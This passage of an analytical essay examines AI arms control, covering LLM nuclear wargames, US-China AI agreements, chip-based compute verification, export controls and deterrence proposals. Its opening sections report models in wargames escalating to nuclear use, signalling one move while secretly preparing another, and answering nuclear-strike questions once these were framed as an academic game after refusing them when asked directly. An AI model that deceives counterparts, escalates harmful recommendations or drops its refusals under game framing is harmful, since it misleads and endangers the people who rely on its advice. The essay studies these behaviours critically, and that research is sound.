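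On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could announce a withdrawal while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers ranking their severity.

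Payne also built in accidents, in which the game occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The game disclosed the accident only to that model, so the action looked like a deliberate attack to its opponent.

No model gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and Payne found that the nuclear taboo did not stop the models from escalating to nuclear use. Conflicts also sped up when both sides had a record of doing what they said, the opposite of what advocates of deterrence would hope.

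The clearest contrast was between games with and without a deadline. The table excludes the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

One model that seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at a deadline. This is worrying for anyone who wants AI advice in a crisis, because crises have deadlines, and a ministry that tested such a model only without them would have thought it cautious.

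Six games are not many on which to judge a model's character, though. Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three with a deadline. Its mix of opponents also differed between the two conditions. Claude, which won every open-ended game it played, was the opponent in three of GPT-5.2's four open-ended games but only three of its eight deadline games.

Researchers have continued to run such experiments with more models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the tests to proliferation and arms control. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), whose full title includes the advice to ask in Japanese, has nine models play a dispute over a fictional resource called oranium between two countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons. Each round, both countries choose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch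 that destroys the opponent and wins the game). The earlier moves are the same in every version, so a difference in a model's choice at round 10 can come only from the language of the prompt.

That experiment also exposed a problem with the whole method. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when they presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a game may therefore reflect what it has learned about games, in which players are supposed to win and nobody dies. Payne's game always produced a winner, and 18 of the 21 matches ended in a knockout. Real leaders can settle for a draw, and generals, allies and voters can challenge their decisions.

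These games can help show whether a model's advice is stable, but they cannot predict how often a government would go to war on that advice. If a recommendation changes when only the deadline or the language changes, an official should not treat it as a judgement about the crisis. An officer with four minutes left will find it hard to discount such a recommendation, and the human control that Biden and Xi affirmed would not correct the error.

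### Lonergan's case that this is not arms control

Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan (2026) argued in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September agreement was not arms control. She wrote that the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and that neither came with verification or enforcement. She suggested judging the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures instead.

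Lonergan is right about September. The Shenzhen understanding, if China accepts Bessent's version, is harder to classify. A promise not to launch major operations without a human would limit how states use a weapon, and arms control includes even tacit limits on use. But the promise would restrict very little in practice, because neither government is known to have planned to let software start a war, and neither could check whether the other had kept the promise.

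Such measures are possible because they are modest. Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", and in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's latest five-year plan is just as competitive. A channel for reporting accidents would not require either government to slow down. Kissinger and Allison had hoped that private talks between the leaders would lead to formal negotiations, but none of the agreements since 2024 commits either government to them.

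A channel is useful only if the government receiving a message has some reason to believe it. If an American drone attacked a Chinese ship, a Chinese commander might put the chance of an accident at 20 per cent before Washington called to say that it was one. If Washington would always report a real accident, but would also claim one after half of its deliberate attacks, the call should raise the commander's estimate to only 33 per cent. If Washington would lie after only one deliberate attack in twenty, the estimate should rise to 83 per cent. Washington could make its message more credible by withdrawing nearby forces or by opening a sealed record of the attack, of the kind Gubrud and Altmann proposed for autonomous weapons.

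A crisis channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. RealClearWorld's *Why Beijing Ignores Washington’s Red Phone* (2026) dismisses the 2025 announcement of new military channels as a ritual unlikely to have practical effect. Chinese officials have long suspected that American crisis measures make it safer for the United States to patrol close to China, and have compared them to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. This objection may not apply to an AI channel, because a runaway program threatens China as much as the United States, wherever their ships are.

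Staffing is a more immediate weakness. Bessent and He can speak for their leaders on trade, but neither commands forces or tests models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University, China has not publicly set out what it wants from the dialogue, so the United States has proposed much of the agenda. The 2024 Geneva talks had similar faults, as the wrong people attended and the two sides had no shared purpose.

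### What the Incidents at Sea Agreement did

A successful confidence-building measure can be dull and precise. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's bows and aimed their guns at each other. Aircraft flew low over enemy ships as if to attack. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Any such encounter could have led a nervous captain to open fire.

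In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for how their navies behaved near each other. Ships watching the other side's vessels had to keep a safe distance. Crews were not to simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Ships had to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together, and each side had to give notice of dangerous exercises. The two navies reported incidents to each other through their attachés and met every year to review complaints.

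Dangerous encounters became less common after the agreement, even though it did not remove any ships and the Soviet navy kept growing. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s probably account for some of the improvement, but the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations had become much worse. The agreement did not settle political disputes about where ships could go. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

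The naval agreement worked because the navies ran it themselves, both had crews to lose, and each captain could see whether the other was complying. The last reason mattered most, and an agreement on military AI would lack it. A captain with binoculars can see a gun pointed at the bridge, but an observer cannot tell whether a human approved a drone's attack.

The agreement's rules also do not fully cover drones. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that this would have violated the agreement if the Reaper had been crewed. The article concedes that successful confidence-building measures have been rare, but proposes that the United States and China amend their existing agreements on encounters at sea and in the air to cover uncrewed craft.

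Rules for how unmanned boats behave near crewed ships are a better starting point than a general promise of human control. The two governments could require an unmanned boat to display a signal identifying it as unmanned, keep a set distance from crewed ships and never point a weapon at one. Sailors could see whether a boat was following all three rules without reading any code. If a boat broke them because of a software fault, its owner would have a specific incident to explain, and officers on both sides would already know each other from the annual meetings. The rules would not cover AI in nuclear command, but they would apply to the encounters in which a machine is most likely to start a crisis by accident.

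### The wider voluntary pledges

The United States and China have also dealt with military AI in larger groups, but with less success. In February 2023 the United States issued a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. It asks states to obey the laws of war, test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but a revision that November dropped this. Almost 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia were not among them.

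The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits, known as REAIM, on responsible AI in the military domain. The United States and China both supported the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, backed a more detailed text, but China refused. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text, among them Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Neither the United States nor China signed, although the text contained little beyond calls for human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training.

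## Proposals to limit AI chips and training

The voluntary pledges cover how armed forces use AI, which outsiders can rarely observe. Some researchers propose limiting how much AI each state can build instead. They would cap compute, the processing power used to train a model, because it comes from chips that inspectors can find and count.

### Why chips resemble fissile material

Nuclear inspectors track plutonium and enriched uranium because nobody can build a bomb without one of them and both are hard to make. Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can produce them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

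Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts day and night and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, compares AI chips to uranium centrifuges. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how they are used. Likewise, the same chips can train a useful model or one that writes cyber weapons.

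AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. Every bomb needs its own fissile material, but a developer can copy a trained model without limit, so seizing the chips after a forbidden training run has finished does not remove the model.

### What a limit could reach

The number of chips a training run needs is its total number of operations divided by the number each chip can perform in the time available. A run of 10^27 operations lasting 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would need about 289,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw roughly 290 megawatts. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips are often idle until data arrives, so this estimate assumes 40 per cent of that rate, or about 3.5 × 10^21 operations per chip over the 100 days. Nvidia's newer B200 chips are about 2.5 times as fast, so the same run would need about 116,000 of them.

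Proposed agreements set very different ceilings. Koopmanschap and Barten list strict limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations for a single run. The choice largely decides whether anyone could find a violator:

| Ceiling on a training run | H100s needed for 100 days | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|
| **10^27 operations** | 289,000 | One or more very large sites with rows of cooling towers |
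| **10^25 operations** | 2,900 | A building with cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| **10^24 operations** | 290 | The equivalent of about three shipping containers with ordinary air conditioning |

Most battlefield AI falls far below even the lowest of these ceilings. The model that guides a drone to its target runs on one small chip inside the drone. If training it took 10^20 operations, a single H100 could do that in about three days, and a ceiling of 10^27 would be ten million times higher than the training required. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concede in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

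A compute limit would have changed little about the drone war in Ukraine. It could apply to successors of the general-purpose models that find software flaws, and of the language model that reportedly suggested targets in the Iran war, because developers train such models in very large data centres. It would therefore affect cyber operations and advice to commanders more than weapons at the front.

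### How inspectors would check

Under Shavit's proposal, a register would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and store a hash of it, the kind of short fingerprint that Gubrud and Altmann proposed for records of attacks. The owner would keep a history of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

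Inspectors would then pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner would have to produce a training history that leads to each fingerprint, and inspectors could test it by repeating parts of the training. Shavit thinks it would be very difficult to construct a false history that leads to exactly the same fingerprint, though nobody has proved this.

Random checks work well against big runs. If a forbidden run uses n of the C chips on the register, and each of those n chips holds evidence of it, the chance that s inspections miss all of them is about:

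(1 − n / C)^s

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips. A training run on 289,000 chips would use about 1.4 per cent of them, so inspecting about 160 chips at random would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the run. For a run of 10^24 operations on 290 chips, the same chance would require about 160,000 inspections.

Shavit's own calculation is more conservative because it allows for chips that happen to have saved no fingerprint. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could detect training runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in a world with ten million chips. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, so the task could take about twice as many inspectors, which is still a modest number for an international agency.

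The scheme would also have to protect secrets, which Coe and Vaynman found difficult in other kinds of arms control. Shavit suggests that owners could remove a server's storage and send the server to a neutral site, so that no foreign inspector enters the data centre. Inspectors would compare fingerprints and run tests without taking the model or its training data.

### What exists and what nobody has built

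Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale training and use. If one failed, the others might still catch a violation.

| Method | What it would do | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Record which programs a chip has run | Basic versions are common, but none would yet convince a hostile government. |
| **Devices on network cables** | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Designs and early research |
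| **Power and other sensors** | Check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Early measurements |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Let staff report violations safely | Could start soon, but depend on someone being willing to talk |
| **Interviews with staff** | Expose inconsistent accounts | Could start soon, but people can lie |
| **National intelligence** | Look for secret sites and projects | In use, but agencies can rarely show others their evidence |

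The technical methods have advanced since that survey, though mostly in research papers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither government has to trust a processor the other supplied. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to a real Nvidia H200 chip, including periods of training hidden among the ordinary work of answering users. An inspector would worry about this kind of deception, but a test on one chip doesn't show that the method could audit a site with hundreds of thousands.

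Inspectors can visit data centres without any new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would try to detect active deception, are not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspection as relatively established and audits of rented cloud computing as novel.

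No international chip register exists either. Even so, Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is more than three times the number in the 10^27 example, though no single owner is likely to hold them all.

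Undeclared chips are the most serious gap, because none of the methods for checking known chips work on them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. If a government does try, they cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s hardly matters, because at 40 per cent use it would need almost eight years to complete 10^27 operations, but one with 100,000 would need only about 290 days.

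Their lower figure rests on a single study of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But detection will get harder. As developers find more efficient methods, a given ability takes less compute, so a limit meant to prevent it has to be lowered. If the compute required halved every year, a model that now takes 289,000 chips would take 2,900 in less than seven years. Inspectors would then have to find buildings that look ordinary. A compute limit could therefore delay an ability for several years, but it could not prevent it permanently.

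### Export controls are not arms control

Since October 2022, the United States has banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Unlike arms control, which both sides agree to, export controls restrict one side while the other keeps building, and China gains nothing by complying.

Washington extended the controls on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Sellers will also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place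 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain the licences. The concern stems partly from Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The controls seem to have had a large effect on hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, yet it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At 40 per cent use, the 10^27-operation training run would take about a year at Horinger and less than four weeks at Colossus 2.

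China could spread its chips across more sites, so comparing two sites does not establish the gap between the two countries. But production estimates also suggest that China is behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they blame export controls for limiting Huawei's growth. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article in favour of keeping the controls, estimates that three million imported H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

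Some of the shortage results from China's own policy. The United States licensed sales of the H200 to China in 2026, but Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had not shipped any. American rules required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

### A large gap in chips, a small gap in models

The gap between the best models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four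 months since January 2026.

Four years of export controls have not kept Chinese developers more than a few months behind the best public models. Raschka cautions that the real gap could be wider, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be if China could buy all the chips it wanted.

The controls may do more to limit how much AI China can use. A country trains a model once, but every copy it runs to search for software flaws or analyse drone video needs its own chips. If two countries had equally good models but one had 25 times as much compute, it could run about 25 times as many copies. That would matter in a long cyber campaign, but much less to a small group that needs one good copy for a single attack.

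A limit on training would not stop people from using models whose weights have already been released. If the United States and China agreed to train nothing more powerful than today's best models, anyone with suitable hardware could still use the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and adapt it to new purposes.

A training limit would therefore also need a rule on which models companies may publish. A cap on training would restrain the United States more, because it has more chips, while a limit on publication would restrain China more, because its companies release the strongest open models. Each government would have something to trade, although neither has proposed such a deal.

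Export controls could help or hinder such an agreement. Shavit suggested that the United States might relax its restrictions if the two governments agreed on acceptable uses and could check them. Openness would then earn access to chips, much as accepting IAEA inspections earns states access to civilian nuclear technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also presents enforcing export rules as a chance to test tools for later agreements.

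But a full Chinese register would show Washington which chips had arrived illegally and which companies to cut off next. Export controls also push China to build a separate supply chain that outsiders would find harder to monitor. Epoch AI expects Huawei's disadvantage in usable high-speed memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, though it expects Nvidia to get more computing out of the same memory. If Washington plans to offer chips in return for inspections, the offer will be worth more before China can supply itself.

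### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

States might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that no superpower would let a rival gain a vast lead in AI, because the rival could lose control of a superintelligent system and endanger everyone's survival, or keep control and dominate all other states. The three therefore expect states to disable any project that threatens to succeed, first through sabotage and cyber attacks and, in the extreme, by bombing data centres.

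If each government expects such an attack, it should hesitate to bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in imitation of mutual assured destruction. They think this situation is already emerging, and that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence has a serious flaw. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, so a government with survivable missiles can wait until after an attack to respond. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival succeeds, using intelligence about research that has not yet harmed anyone. If it waits for certainty, it may be too late. This creates pressure to strike first, which arms control tries to remove.

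Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who research AI policy, objected in 2025 that AI progress has no clear point at which an attack would be justified, that a rival might not notice when such a point was reached, and that sabotage might only delay a project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence. It prefers deterrence to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but doubts that deterrence could halt progress permanently and warns of military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyber attacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

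Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in an essay later in 2025, arguing that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge because a government that merely fears discovery already has a reason to hold back. They also proposed drawing a clearer line at the point where AI takes over AI research and begins to improve itself with little human help. They consider the alternatives to deterrence worse.

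The reply about imperfect knowledge is reasonable, since risks that governments could not measure have often deterred them. The proposed line is less convincing because AI companies are automating their research one task at a time, and a rival would have to guess from outside when that research no longer needed people. A wrong guess could start a war over a project still years from success.

The reply also understates the problem of delay. If an attack destroyed half of Colossus 2, the remaining chips could still complete the 10^27 run in about seven weeks instead of less than four. To stop a determined government, a rival would have to destroy nearly all of that government's large sites, or keep attacking them as they were rebuilt. Neither would help if a copy of the finished model already existed elsewhere.

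The prediction that superpowers will not tolerate a large disadvantage has not yet had a clear test. China is not known to have sabotaged Colossus 2, although the site is far larger than China's own. China may not see the gap as dangerous while its models are only months behind, or it may doubt that an attack would work.

MAIM could even make a compute limit harder to verify. A rival could use a register of data centres, like a list of Ukraine's drone workshops, to choose targets. A government that expected sabotage would have good reason to move its chips underground or divide them among many small sites. Satellite images would then no longer show the large installations that make it possible to count compute.

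## What a new concept of AI arms control would have to contain

AI chips are an exception among the AI cases because outsiders can count most of them. In the other cases, the danger comes mainly from how armed forces use software that outsiders cannot inspect.

| Case | What a limit would cover | Can outsiders count it? | Does attack or defence gain? | Who would have to agree | How to check compliance | What states have agreed |
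|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US-Soviet nuclear arms** | Launchers, later warheads | Yes | In effect defence, because retaliation was certain | Two governments | Satellites, later inspectors | Binding treaties, the last of which expired in February 2026 |
| **AI-assisted targeting (Minab)** | How officers check a target before a strike | No | Unclear | Every state that uses such software | Targeting records, opened after a strike | The laws of war and some voluntary pledges |
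| **Drones in Ukraine** | Drones' range, or what they may attack | Drones partly, their software not | Defence at the front, attack far behind it | Russia and Ukraine | Observation of strikes | No limits, only a short Ukrainian pause in refinery strikes |
| **AI in cyber operations** | Attacks on infrastructure, secret stocks of software flaws | No | Depends on how fast defenders repair flaws | Almost every state | Attribution after an attack | Eleven voluntary norms |
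| **Autonomous weapons (Geneva)** | Types of target, area, duration | No | Varies with the weapon | 128 parties, by consensus | Attack records, wreckage | Two more years of drafting, with legal force undecided |
| **American-Chinese understandings** | Military decisions without a human | No | Unclear, though haste favours whoever strikes first | Two governments | Almost impossible from outside | A nuclear pledge, an incident channel, and a wider pledge that only Washington describes |
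| **AI chips and training** | Size of training runs, release of models | Chips mostly, copied models not | Unclear | The United States, China and the main chip-making countries | Chip register, satellites, inspections | Nothing, since export controls are one-sided |

States have agreed on numerical limits only for nuclear weapons. Their agreements on AI cover conduct, such as keeping people in charge or not attacking power grids, and none adds a binding rule. Two studies from 2023 help explain why.

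### Wanting a limit and being able to keep it

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) judge a proposed limit by how desirable and how feasible it is. States want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful because it is cruel, cannot spare civilians, or makes war more likely. Almost every state has given up poison gas, but the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, which cause far more suffering, because they find them so useful. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control most often succeeds for weapons of no special value.

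A limit is feasible when its terms are clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and few states have to agree. Many early rules did not meet these conditions. The ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915, which used canisters, was technically legal. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. Then in August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A malfunctioning drone could end a modern agreement in the same way.

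Legal status seems to matter less than the fear of retaliation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

A ban on AI guidance for drones fails this test because drones need it to get past jammers. A ban on letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons does much better. Its meaning is clear, few states have such weapons, and no government is known to want to hand that decision to software. But outsiders cannot check whether states comply. A duty to keep targeting records would not require an army to give up any weapons, but it would expose mistakes, and governments may resist that even more.

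History is less encouraging for the Geneva draft, because complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances, as the old limits on bombing cities and on submarine attacks did. The draft mostly regulates autonomous weapons by area, duration and type of target, so armies would have to interpret it during battle. A complete ban on machines that select people as targets would be simpler to follow, but more armies would have to give up a capability.

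### Telling military from civilian use

Almost all weapons technology has civilian uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some arms control agreements fail. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that it also matters how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

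| | The technology has few uses | The technology has many uses in the armed forces and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | The best prospects. Example: long-range missiles from the 1970s | Limits can work if inspectors see little or stay away. Example: warships between the world wars |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Limits can work with close inspection. Example: nuclear material | The worst prospects. Examples: drones and cyber weapons |

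A technology's place in this table can change. In the early 1960s the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the Soviet military. The United States wanted inspectors at both space and missile sites before it would agree to freeze missile numbers, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. Vaynman and Volpe think these differences made the missile agreements of the 1970s easier to reach, as a separate factor from the better satellites that Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

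Nuclear inspections were acceptable because a plant that can make reactor fuel or bomb material is separate from the rest of the armed forces, so an inspector learns little there about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried about industrial espionage by Soviet inspectors, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies. The worst group consists of drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since 1970. That group has produced only one arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. AI is not on the list because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that military and civilian AI are inseparable, and that economic competition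 would keep driving AI forward even if governments overcame their military rivalry.

AI-guided drones and AI-built cyber weapons clearly belong in the worst group. Large AI data centres are a better prospect for arms control. Their chips serve both civilian and military users, but inspecting a commercial site that holds no military secrets would be more like inspecting a nuclear plant than a Ukrainian drone workshop.

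States can also base a ban on something visible. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small armed drones could prohibit all small armed drones instead of trying to identify the intelligent ones. The superpowers made a similar choice about nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 only the number of annual on-site inspections divided them on a complete test ban. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted at least seven. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without sending inspectors to the other's territory. They left out underground tests, which continued for decades.

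A rule that bans an act does not require anyone to sort civilian technology from military. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, which soldiers would notice, and did not restrict the chemical industry that could make it. Likewise, using a program to shut down a hospital's network would break a rule against such attacks, whether its author wrote it for an army or for a company that tests security. Investigators would still have to find out who ran the program.

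### The proposals of 2026

In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that restraint should begin before armed forces depend on a technology. In April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which Potter directs, brought together more than 100 people from governments, universities, American national laboratories and AI companies. They met in Pacific Grove, California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

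The organisers later published seven principles on AI and nuclear and biological security. Under three of them, humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, AI developers should help anticipate risks, and AI must not enable attacks on nuclear or biological facilities. Shaw and colleagues worry more about capable states than about terrorists using chatbots. AI could help such a state overcome the last technical obstacles to building a bomb, or persuade its leaders that they have a brief chance to win a war.

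Early restraint has worked before, as when states banned nuclear weapons from the seabed and from orbit before anyone relied on them there. But early forecasts can be wrong. In 1899 states banned expanding bullets in war, and police forces now use them because they are less likely to pass through a person and hit a bystander. It is also too late for early limits on armed drones or AI-assisted targeting. The Asilomar principles contain no thresholds and don't specify who would check compliance, so for now they offer a forum more than a set of limits. The organisers plan a second conference for April 2027.

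The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, goes much further and calls for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. The two governments would together stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and AI companies would sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Ferguson fears that China might otherwise move to control Taiwan and its chip factories before the United States could use its lead in AI to launch a cyber attack.

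Part of this plan is already out of date. Ferguson cited Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months, and Chinese open-weight models had done so by October. A new regime could therefore cover only future models, and it would require China to stop its companies from publishing the weights of their best models.

Ferguson's view of the timing is also doubtful. He concedes that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States, yet he thinks China needs an agreement now because it is behind. A weaker state might just as easily fear that an agreement would make its weakness permanent.

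In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, concentrate on the technical work. They suggest limiting compute for military AI alone, so that civilian research could continue. They expect compute to be more closely linked to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and propose experiments to test this. They also want tamper-resistant monitoring equipment. For now they favour confidence-building measures, because they doubt that governments are ready for formal limits.

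A limit on military AI alone depends on distinguishing it from civilian AI, which Vaynman and Volpe consider very hard. An army could avoid the limit by buying a commercial model such as Claude, which the Pentagon used in the Iran war, and a drone's guidance system needs very little compute in any case.

Fujimoto and Benz are more convincing about the need for researchers. Diplomats cannot write a useful rule requiring a weapon to be predictable unless someone can test for predictability, and there is still no accepted way to establish how a model will behave in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz also point out that each state has reason to want humans to control its enemy's weapons, even if it distrusts those humans, as long as it considers an uncontrolled machine more dangerous.

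### The case that AI arms control would be a disaster

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole idea. Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that AI is a general capability, not a class of weapons. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory". What states compete over is computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think neither inspections nor ceilings can control these. (They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, which has no bearing on whether it is right.)

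Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. American courts would enforce a treaty at home, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed it. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and did not punish. Because China is behind in models and hardware, it would gain from any rule that slowed everyone else. They therefore want the United States to deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

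This is a strong case against caps on AI. A cap on training would restrain the United States more than China, and a secret violation could bring a lasting advantage. But limits on particular uses do not require counting. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, sets no maximum number or power. A rule against letting software launch nuclear weapons, or against attacks on hospital networks, would work the same way.

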